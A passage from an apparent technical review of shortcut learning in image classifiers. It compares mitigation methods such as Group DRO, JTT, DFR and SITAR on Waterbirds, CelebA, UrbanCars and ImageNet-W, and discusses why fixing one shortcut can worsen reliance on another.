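| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 45.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

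Correct group labels are of limited use when they identify very few examples. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Group DRO beat ERM by about 42 points on the full CelebA training set, which has 1,387 blond men. Here the training set has eight, and Group DRO gained about one point on symmetric Blond, which is two of the 165 test images in the smallest group.

The design also put the two older methods at a disadvantage. DFR is meant to retrain on fresh data, but Delzer and Bender gave it 32 of the original training images (372 for Follicles). In most cases, the network already classified all of these images correctly, so retraining had almost no loss to reduce. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to a network that had fitted its training data, though researchers normally use it from the start of training.

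CFKD did best overall. It had the highest average over the four groups, Delzer and Bender's main measure, on six of the nine datasets. It needs no group labels but does need a reliable teacher. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data with groups of equal size, and somebody had to know the shortcut to assemble that data. Delzer and Bender intend this network as a stand-in for a human expert. Bender is the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so the result isn't an independent confirmation.

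They then replaced the true group labels with inferred ones. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) calculates how much each part of an image, or each internal feature, contributed to the network's answer. It then clusters images with similar patterns, and a person decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. Averaging worst-group accuracy over the five datasets for which this produced usable labels gives:

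| Method | True group labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8% | 48.4% |

The unrepaired networks averaged 22.3% on these five datasets and CFKD 64.1%, so using inferred labels was much better than leaving the networks unrepaired. But these averages make SpRAy look better than it was, because they omit the four datasets on which it failed. On CelebA Blond, it often clustered the faces by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images. Even on symmetric Smiling, where Delzer and Bender did use its labels, only 20% of the images it put in one minority group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand, already knowing which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt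 that someone without that knowledge would get the same results.

Label quality is unlikely to explain some of the individual scores. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO scored 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the worse ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the validation set. With two images in a minority group, validation accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that classifies 40% of the group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one scores 100%.

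RR-ClArC had many settings to search over and suffered from this more than most methods. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, training still produced a good network. One of the top 20 candidates would have done about as well on the test set as the network repaired with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to the choice of a much worse one.

### No exceptions at all

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, removed the minority groups entirely from both the training and validation sets. Their Waterbirds training set has only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label perfectly. JTT has nothing to work with in this case, because a first network that follows the background makes no mistakes. Worst-group accuracy on test sets with all four groups was:

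| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair (shortcut: gender) | CelebA, attractiveness (shortcut: smiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.9% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| JTT | 18.8% | 26.3% | 20.9% |
| LfF | 22.2% | 25.3% | 15.5% |
| Chroma-VAE | 11.2% | 54.4% | 53.1% |
| SITAR | 31.0% | 58.9% | 61.0% |

The last two methods use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image. Ideally, each number captures one property, such as colour. Chroma-VAE tries to confine the shortcut to one part of the list and discards that part. SITAR, Pal and colleagues' own method, keeps the whole list z but adds noise to it during training:

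$$\bar z = z+\alpha\,(v\odot e),\qquad v_j=\left|\mathrm{Corr}(\mu_j,y)\right|$$

Here e is random noise, α sets its overall strength, μ_j is the mean value of the j-th number for an image, and v_j is the correlation between that number and the label. The numbers that best predict the label get the most noise, so the classifier learns to depend on them less.

This helps only if the best predictors are shortcuts. Pal and colleagues first tested SITAR on coloured digits, which they designed to meet this condition. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could match its label only 75% of the time, while its colour matched more often. When colour matched every time in training, ERM, JTT and LfF all scored 0% on digits with mostly reversed colours, and SITAR scored 70.3%. When colour was unrelated to the label, SITAR scored about four points lower than ERM.

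In most real tasks, the core feature determines the label almost completely. SITAR's assumption can then hold only if the autoencoder encodes the core feature in many numbers and the shortcut in a few. On Waterbirds, SITAR reached 31.0%, the best in the table but still well below chance. Pal and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of isolating a background in raw pixels, and note that SITAR reached 87.3% with a pretrained network. But that experiment also used the standard training set, which includes exceptions to the shortcut, and they chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The higher score could be due as much to those two changes as to the pretraining.

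### Why training data can't identify the shortcut

SITAR and JTT both replace group labels with an assumption about what shortcuts are like. Alavi, crediting Lin and colleagues (2022), argues that any method without group labels needs some substitute for them, because two causal models can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay linked to the label.

A made-up example with two features shows how. Suppose each photograph shows a bird with a flat or pointed bill, against water or land, and has an unexplained label of 1 or 0. Flat bills and water usually go with 1. In one possible world, the labels record the kind of bird. The bill matches the label 90% of the time everywhere, but the background matches it 90% of the time only because of where this photographer liked to work. In a second world, the labels record the type of site. The background is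 the reliable feature, and the bills match because of which birds were visiting that season. In both worlds, given the label, whether one feature matches it is independent of whether the other does.

Now take new photographs for which the accidental link has reversed, so that it holds only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 photographs in each case:

| Features that match the label | Training, either world | New photographs, first world | New photographs, second world |
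|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and background | 810 | 90 | 90 |
| Bill only | 90 | 810 | 10 |
| Background only | 90 | 10 | 810 |
| Neither | 10 | 90 | 90 |

A classifier that follows the bill and one that follows the background each get 900 training photographs right. On the new photographs, the bill classifier gets 900 right in one world and 100 in the other, and the background classifier does the reverse. Every rule for using these two features averages 500 correct over the two worlds. When the features agree, any answer is right for 90 photographs and wrong for 90. When they disagree, a rule loses in one world whatever it gains in the other. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates in the training column more precise.

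Group labels specify which feature counts as the shortcut. If a researcher names the background as the spurious attribute, a classifier that relies on the bill scores 90% in every group, while one that relies on the background scores 0% in the minority groups. If the researcher names the bill instead, the ranking reverses, even though the photographs are the same.

The argument rules out a method that works on every dataset with no outside information, but a method could still work on the datasets people have, where shortcuts may have something in common and people know what the labels mean.

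### Where the missing information can come from

One source is a general assumption about shortcuts. JTT works if the network learns the shortcut first, so a shortcut that networks learn slowly could defeat it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, assume instead that the shortcut is the stronger feature. In their simplified model, the core feature has size 1, and the shortcut has size B and matches the label with probability ρ. If

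$$B^2(2\rho-1)>1$$

then an example that breaks the correlation lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to that of its own, ignoring noise, and distances alone reveal the minority groups. With ρ = 0.95, B has to exceed only about 1.05. With ρ = 0.6, it has to exceed about 2.24. Li and colleagues report that a method built on this idea raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on average over ERM, across four image and text tasks and a medical dataset.

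They object to methods that treat the simpler feature as the shortcut, since such a method for coloured digits would fail if the task changed from naming the digit to naming the colour. Their own assumption is less tied to one task, but it still fails in the two-world example, where a rule that removes the stronger feature would remove the same feature in both worlds and be wrong in one of them.

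Data from several sources, called environments, can provide firmer evidence. Invariant risk minimization trains a network to use only features whose link to the label is stable across environments. In the example, a second archive in which the bill still matched 90% of the time and the background only 60% would point to the first world. The method requires a record of which archive each photograph came from. It also requires the shortcut's link to the label to vary between archives while the core feature's stays the same, so a second archive by the same photographer, with the same habits, would not help.

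Edits supply the information more directly. To replace the background and keep the label is to declare that the background doesn't matter. Alavi analyses what happens when the program that checks the edits sometimes lets through one that has changed the bird. Suppose the core feature matches the label with probability p, and one shortcut that the edits don't touch matches it with probability ρ. In his linear model, with plenty of noisy data, every group stays correct as long as the share of bad edits is below

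$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

For p = 0.98 and ρ = 0.95, that is about 3%. The tolerance for bad edits can be far lower when the data are noiseless. In one of his simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it, though regularization restored some tolerance. In the version of his procedure that proposes edits from the model's own mistakes, a language model discards any suggestion that concerns the object itself. This filter is how knowledge of the core feature enters the procedure.

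Pretraining can supply the core feature if the earlier data covered it, but something else still has to select that feature. A network pretrained on ImageNet probably has features for both birds and water, which makes the bird easier to learn from a few examples, but the network may still rely on the water. Kirichenko and colleagues got a network that relied on the background to classify by the bird, but only by retraining the last layer on groups of equal size. A model pretrained on captioned images may be able to select the bird from the word "waterbird", provided that the caption writers used the word for the bird and not the scene.

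That leaves people who know the subject, such as the expert CFKD would use as its teacher. The expert must be able to judge altered images. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why. The altered tissue looked plausible to them, but they lacked the medical training to tell whether it was.

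## What happens when the data contain a shortcut nobody labelled?

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, which its users know about, but an ordinary collection of photographs may have several, and whoever labels it may know about only one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Let Samples Speak*) tested mitigation methods in that situation in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). They found that methods that made a network rely less on one shortcut often made it rely more on another.

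### UrbanCars

The main test is UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures labelled by the car's body type. "Urban" cars include sedans, coupes and hatchbacks, and "country" cars include pickups, vans and SUVs. Each picture has a car in the middle, a smaller object to its right and a photograph of a place behind both. Urban backgrounds include alleys, crosswalks and petrol stations, while country backgrounds are forest, field and desert roads. The objects are street furniture, such as fire hydrants and parking meters, or farm animals.

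The background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the object. Li and colleagues chose the two independently for each kind of car, so the probabilities multiply:

| Background | Object | Share of training set | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Unusual | Usual | 4.75% | 380 |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.75% | 380 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 0.25% | 20 |

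Each row covers one group of urban cars and one of country cars, which makes eight groups. The smallest two have ten pictures each. Half of the 8,000 training pictures show urban cars, so UrbanCars does not have the class imbalance that complicates scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. The test set has 500 pictures, split about evenly among the eight groups.

### Measuring two shortcuts separately

The lowest of the eight group accuracies usually comes from pictures in which both the background and the object are unusual. Li and colleagues objected that worst-group accuracy therefore reveals little about pictures in which only one of them is. They replaced it with three gaps, each of which compares accuracy on a set S of test pictures with in-distribution accuracy, the average over all groups weighted by their share of the training set:

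$$\text{gap}_S=\mathrm{acc}_S-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}$$

For the background gap, S contains the pictures with an unusual background and a usual object. For the object gap, S contains those with a usual background and an unusual object. For the joint gap, S contains those in which both are unusual. A gap of −10 means that accuracy on S is 10 points below in-distribution accuracy.

A ResNet-50 trained by ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% on pictures where only the background was unusual (a background gap of −15.3 points), 86.4% where only the object was unusual (an object gap of −11.2), and 28.4% where both were unusual (a joint gap of −69.2). The joint gap is far larger than the other two combined. When only one cue is unusual, the background and the object point to different classes and the model can use the car to decide between them, but when both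 are unusual, they point to the same wrong class.

### Labels for only one shortcut

Li and colleagues then ran four methods that use shortcut labels. Earlier sections described Group DRO, DFR and the discarding method that Idrissi and colleagues recommend, here called SUBG. The fourth method, domain-independent training (DI), trains a separate output layer for each value of the shortcut (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025, *VB-Mitigator*).

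Each method ran once with labels for both shortcuts, once with only background labels and once with only object labels. The same restriction applied to the validation labels that Li and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. They also repeated ERM under each restriction, which shows how much the choice of stopping point matters by itself. All figures are averages over six runs, and the gaps are in percentage points:

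| Labels available | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ERM (stopping point only) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | DI | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Both | SUBG | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Both | DFR | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Background | ERM (stopping point only) | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
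| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | DI | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | SUBG | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | ERM (stopping point only) | 97.6% | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | DI | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | SUBG | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
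| Object | DFR | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Every method narrowed all three gaps when it had labels for both shortcuts. With labels for only one, every method narrowed that shortcut's gap but widened the other's. The stopping point can't explain this, because the ERM rows barely differ.

The same eight runs also show that worst-group accuracy can mislead, because it can rise while accuracy on another group falls. In all of them, accuracy rose on the hardest pictures, those in which both cues are unusual. Group DRO with background labels raised it from 29.3% to 39.5%, but accuracy on pictures with only an unusual object fell from 86.5% to 69.1%.

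SUBG with object labels had the largest side effect. Those labels divide the training set into four groups, and SUBG cuts each one to the size of the smallest, 200 pictures, which leaves 800. Among the 800, the object no longer predicts the label, but the background still matches it about 95% of the time. The network also trains on only a tenth as many cars. On pictures where only the background is unusual, SUBG's accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 82.2% for ERM.

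With both sets of labels, SUBG has to cut each of the eight groups to ten pictures, which leaves 80 for training. Its gaps are small mainly because it does poorly everywhere, with an in-distribution accuracy of only 71.1%. Gaps can therefore be misleading too, unless the reader also checks the in-distribution accuracy.

Each gap depends on an accuracy measured on about 125 test pictures, which sampling error alone could shift by about 7 or 8 points either way. Group DRO increased the object gap by 15.6 points and SUBG increased the background gap by 44.8, both well beyond that error. With background labels, DFR increased the object gap by only 2.3 points, or about three pictures. Li and colleagues count any increase over ERM as a Whac-a-Mole result, including one of 0.9 points for AugMix, which distorts training pictures. Averaging six runs reduces the noise from training but not from the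 choice of test pictures, which are the same in every run.

### Inferring the labels from early mistakes

JTT gives extra weight to the examples that a briefly trained first network gets wrong. It might seem to avoid this problem because nobody specifies the shortcut in advance. Li and colleagues tested JTT, Learning from Failure (LfF) and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL). EIIL also trains a network briefly but uses it to infer groups, which Li and colleagues then passed to Group DRO.

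| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

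A second pass through the data reversed which shortcut got worse. To find out why, Li and colleagues compared an ERM network's answers on the balanced validation set with the car, background and object labels. After one pass, the answers matched the background label 82.6% of the time, the object label 60.6% and the car label 55.2%. After two, they matched the background label 71.2% of the time, the object label about 71% and the car label 63.4%.

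The first network's early mistakes are therefore mostly on pictures with an unusual background. JTT gives these pictures extra weight in the second round, but the object still matches the label in most of them, so the final network can rely on the object instead. This explains the one-pass results fairly well. For the two-pass results, Li and colleagues say that the first network has switched to relying on the object and so helps to identify pictures with unusual objects. But by then it followed the two cues about equally, so it isn't clear why the background gap grows to −23.3 points.

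Training the first network for longer didn't help. On UrbanCars, the 40 to 60 passes that had worked well on Waterbirds gave joint gaps between −67.9 and −70.5 points, about the same as ERM, and by then the first network may have been making too few mistakes for JTT to use. Li and colleagues also gave LfF a second biased network, hoping each would pick up a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly worse than ERM's.

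Some methods that had no information about the shortcuts avoided the effect. Spectral decoupling, which penalises a network for very large outputs, left the background gap at −15.0 points and narrowed the object gap to −3.6 and the joint gap to −36.1. But CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training picture into another, widened the background gap to −45.0 points and the joint gap to −86.5, though it narrowed the object gap to −4.8. CutMix is commonly used to improve ordinary accuracy, so a training method chosen for unrelated reasons may make a network rely more on a shortcut.

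### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues proposed their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, which edits each shortcut separately. On UrbanCars, it makes two extra versions of the training data. The first puts each car and its usual object on a background from the other class. The second keeps the background but replaces the object with one from the other class. A single network extracts features from all the pictures, but each of the three versions of the data, including the unedited one, has its own last layer.

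A further layer learns to recognise which kind of edit a picture has had. For a new picture x, its answer determines the weight w_d(x) that each last layer's output f_d(x) gets:

$$f(x)=\sum_{d} w_d(x)\,f_d(x)$$

The layers are separate because one edit can interfere with another. For example, repainting a picture to counter a texture shortcut may make a watermark stand out more. Li and colleagues also prevent the edit-recognising layer from changing the shared features, because it would otherwise teach the network to represent the shortcuts more clearly.

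Last Layer Ensemble had an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 and 2.7 points when one of the two cues was unusual, and by 5.9 points, to 90.8%, when both were. Letting the edit-recognising layer affect the features increased this last drop slightly, to 7.7 points. Training only the last layers on top of a frozen network gave a drop of 43.3 points, so most of the improvement depended on learning new features from the edited pictures.

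The method doesn't need a shortcut label for each training picture, but someone has to specify the number and types of shortcuts and have a way to edit each one. On UrbanCars, the edits also require outlines of the car and the object. As with JTT, Li and colleagues used validation labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training. Because the edits cover both UrbanCars shortcuts, we can't tell from the result what would happen with a third, unlisted one.

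### A watermark on cardboard boxes

UrbanCars was deliberately built with two shortcuts, but Li and colleagues also found one in ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "carton" (a cardboard box). Many of its training pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those pictures correctly, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall.

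Maps of which pixels influenced the network's answer highlighted the watermark. This was only weak evidence, because the watermark lies on top of the box. Li and colleagues suggest this overlap may be why earlier researchers missed the shortcut. They tested the watermark's effect directly by making ImageNet-W, which adds the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times, as a semi-transparent white watermark across the middle of every validation picture.

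ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop across the models in the main comparison was 10.7 points, and a few of those models are listed below. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer network design. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and SWAG is a network pretrained on 3.6 billion images.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Change with watermark | Change on cartons |
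|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| Average over all models | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The 19 models compared date from 2022 or earlier, and seven are versions of ResNet-50, which raise the average drop. The largest networks lost between 3 and 6 points. CLIP's training data are not fully public, but Li and colleagues found cartons with similar watermarks in LAION, a public collection of up to two billion captioned images used to train other versions of CLIP. More data therefore doesn't guarantee that a shortcut disappears.

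However, the drop in overall accuracy reflects more than this shortcut. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by about 7.6 points, so wrong "carton" answers probably explain less than a third of its 26.7-point drop. For CLIP, the same probability rose by only 0.01 points. The rest of the drop in accuracy may come from large characters covering part of the picture. The change on cartons is more specific to the shortcut, but it is based on 50 pictures, so CLIP's 12-point change represents only six of them.

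The wording also makes a large difference. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by only 6.1 points with Chinese characters for the numbers one to six, 6.4 with the English word "shortcut", and 12.3 with a Korean translation. The gain on cartons ranged from 4 points for Arabic to 40 for the text in ImageNet-W. Li and colleagues conclude that networks respond to the presence of a watermark rather than its content. But they chose the version with the largest effect, so a typical watermark would do less harm than the headline figures suggest.

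Li and colleagues also tested the Whac-a-Mole effect on ImageNet, using shortcuts nobody had planted. Besides the watermark, they measured reliance on texture, with pictures repainted in the style of paintings, and on background, with objects moved to other scenes. Their ERM network lost 69.4 points on the repainted pictures and gained 30 points on watermarked cartons. Training on repainted pictures reduced the loss to 64.0 points, but the gain on cartons rose to 36. Training with changed backgrounds narrowed the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points and also increased the gain on cartons. Networks may plausibly rely more on the watermark after such training because both edits leave it in place, and repainting can even sharpen it, but the six-point increase on cartons represents only three pictures.

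ImageNet-W shows that a standard dataset of ordinary photographs contained a shortcut nobody had labelled, and that many networks had learned it. It gives only slight evidence that fixing another shortcut makes networks rely more on this one. UrbanCars shows that side effect clearly, but in composite pictures with two equally strong cues. The cues are also independent given the label, which is rarely true of real street scenes, where a fire hydrant usually has a street behind it. Neither test measures how often fixing one shortcut in a dataset of ordinary photographs would make networks rely more on another.

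### Later tests, including newer models

Alavi repeated the UrbanCars experiment in 2026 with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. JTT again reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other, closing the background gap and widening the object gap to −16.4 points. Its worst-group accuracy was still 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM. Group DRO reached 80.5% and DFR 86.9%.

DFR did much better here than in the original experiment, where its accuracy on pictures with two unusual cues was only 44.5%. Li and colleagues had retrained the last layer on a balanced sample of the original training pictures. That sample can't have had more than 80 pictures, and the network had probably learned most of them already, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments. Alavi describes DFR as using group-labelled validation data, so his version probably retrained on pictures that were new to the network.

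CLIP is a harder test for methods that take descriptions of the shortcut as input. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple linear classifier trained on CLIP's fixed features with methods that first remove the shortcut from those features. PRISM uses a language model to suggest shortcuts from the class names, then learns a projection that makes the features insensitive to them. PRISM-mini uses a simpler projection. In a second set of runs, Mertia and colleagues specified the two shortcuts for both methods.

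| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group by background | Worst group by object | Worst of all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 81.18% | 68.55% | 65.32% | 38.71% |
| PRISM, shortcuts from language model | 61.49% | 32.30% | 33.10% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, told both shortcuts | 67.94% | 49.20% | 45.20% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini, shortcuts from language model | 73.79% | 52.40% | 51.60% | 11.29% |
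| PRISM-mini, told both shortcuts | 76.61% | 56.45% | 57.26% | 20.97% |

Naming the shortcuts correctly helped, but leaving the features unchanged worked better. Each group has about 62 test pictures, so 38.71% is 24 correct answers and 3.23% is two, a difference too large to be chance. A language model can infer that country cars often appear on country roads, but Mertia and colleagues think it has no basis for inferring the second shortcut, which exists only because of how the pictures were composed.

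Mertia and colleagues suggest that the Whac-a-Mole effect probably explains why the methods fail even when both shortcuts are known. The directions for the two shortcuts in CLIP's features have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical. Removing one may therefore leave part of the other, which the classifier can then use. But if the classifier had switched from one shortcut to the other, we might expect one of the two middle columns to fall less than the other, and both fell by similar amounts in every row. Similar falls would also occur if the projection had removed information about the car, a possibility the paper raises.

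Their own method doesn't need a description of the shortcut. It selects pairs of training pictures that have different labels but very similar CLIP features, then learns a linear map that moves the pictures in each pair apart. Of the 986 most similar pairs it selected, 94.8% shared a background type or an object type, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million pairs of an urban and a country car. Mertia and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 81.18%, compared with 61.29% for the best competing method. However, 81.18% is also the overall accuracy they give for the classifier with no removal, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The method also assumes that whatever gives two differently labelled pictures similar CLIP features is irrelevant to the label.

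*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* separately scores pictures in which both cues are unusual. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) omits that score when it tests three versions of CLIP on UrbanCars. It reports results with only the background or only the object changed, along with an overall average. That average can hide a failure on pictures where both cues are unusual, which is where ERM had its largest gap.

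*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the watermark test to newer models, using images from ten ImageNet classes and the name of another class, such as "church", as the watermark. The watermark greatly reduced the accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP, which are both trained on pictures with text, but DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, was less vulnerable. The suggested reason is that models trained with text learn to use words that appear in a picture. This shortcut differs from the one on the cartons, where almost any characters had the same effect. The main experiments use only pairs of class and watermark that had already caused a large drop in accuracy, so they can show whether a method repairs a known weakness but not how common that weakness is.

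## Why can removing one shortcut make another worse?

On UrbanCars, methods that reduced a network's reliance on the background often increased its errors on pictures with an unusual object. One possible reason is that the network starts using the object because the background no longer predicts the label. Another is that the network uses the object exactly as much as before, but a usual background no longer helps it when the object points to the wrong class.

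### Which cue does a network learn?

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation, with three values of each. In training, each of these four cues predicted the label perfectly. Every picture in one class might show a small red ellipse at the same angle, for example, so a network could get everything right using any one cue. To find out which cue a network had learned, the researchers tested it on pictures that mixed the values freely and scored its answers against each cue in turn. A network that used only colour would score 100% against colour and 33.3% against each of the other cues.

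A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour. A small ResNet also relied mainly on colour, but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. These results hardly changed across ten random initialisations.

Scimeca and colleagues then varied colour at random in training, so that it no longer predicted the label. Size became the dominant cue, which is a fairly pure case of substitution because networks had not relied on size before. On photographs of faces, networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender and more on gender than on age, and gender became the dominant cue once ethnicity was no longer informative.

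They attribute the order to complexity. For each cue, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% error on the training pictures. Colour took about 1,200 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. They argue that many more settings of the parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

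The cues in that experiment were equally reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can rely more on an easy cue even when it is less reliable. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In their artificial data, the core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and they made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number. Deep networks could then rely more on the shortcut even though it was right less often.

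The same thing happened with pictures of a square and a circle, where the square's colour was the core feature and the circle's colour was the shortcut. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the circle's colour was less reliable. Backgrounds may be such strong shortcuts because they usually fill more of a picture than the object does. On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues found that networks were much more sensitive to the background than a statistically optimal classifier would be. Accuracy on birds with a misleading background rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

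They also proved a result about simplified two-layer networks. A purely linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

$$a_i\,\mu_i$$

where a_i is the size of feature i and μ_i increases with its predictivity. By this formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as large. The result gives the direction of the bias but not its strength, and the proof assumes that examples of the same class vary very little.

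Lim and colleagues object to that assumption, because real examples vary a lot. In their model of a linear network, the training examples form clusters, and features of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. These features also keep more influence after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on cluster k is, apart from its sign,

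$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 47.5% of the examples and another with 2.5%. With a variance of 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.02. With a variance of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, so the preference for the common cluster almost disappears. Penalising large outputs, as spectral decoupling does, doesn't remove the preference in this model.

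Lim and colleagues also measured how available a set of labels was to a pretrained ResNet-18, based on how closely the labels matched the components that the network learns fastest. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But they picked the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's test predictions. They report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates.

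### How cues add up

Alavi offers a model of lost support. It is a linear classifier with one core feature and several shortcuts, each of which either agrees or disagrees with the label. Once the label is known, whether one cue agrees tells you nothing about whether another does. If a cue agrees with the label in a share u of the training examples, its salience is

$$s=\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. A shortcut is covered if training varies it at random, for example by replacing the backgrounds, so that it no longer predicts the label. Coverage is the set of shortcuts that a method or test actually varies. The classifier gets a group right exactly when its margin is positive:

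$$\text{margin}=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agree}}}s_j-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{disagree}}}s_j$$

The sum leaves out any shortcut that is covered. Because the rule adds logarithms, it is equivalent to multiplying the odds from independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose that the bird agrees with the label in 93% of the training pictures, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. Their saliences are 2.59, 2.94 and 2.20. For pictures in which the bird itself agrees with the label, the margins are:

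| Cues that disagree with the label | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7.73 | +5.53 | +4.78 | +2.59 |
| Background only | +1.84 | −0.36 | +4.78 | +2.59 |
| Watermark only | +3.33 | +5.53 | +0.39 | +2.59 |
| Both | −2.55 | −0.36 | +0.39 | +2.59 |

In pictures where only the background points to the wrong answer, the bird and the watermark together favour the right answer by about 120 to 1. This outweighs the background's 19 to 1 for the wrong answer, so the classifier is right. After training removes the watermark shortcut, only the bird's 13 to 1 is left against the background's 19 to 1, and the classifier is wrong. It gives the background the same weight in both cases, but the watermark no longer compensates for it.

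Covering the watermark raises the lowest margin from −2.55 to −0.36, but a negative margin is still a wrong answer, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero. The number of failing groups also rises from one to two. Covering the background makes every group correct, although it cuts the margin from 3.33 to 0.39 when only the watermark disagrees.

In this model, covering one more shortcut never reduces the lowest group margin. The worst group is always one in which every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label, so covering any of them removes a term that lowered its margin. Another group can still go from being classified correctly to being misclassified if the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label in that group and its salience was at least as large as the group's margin.

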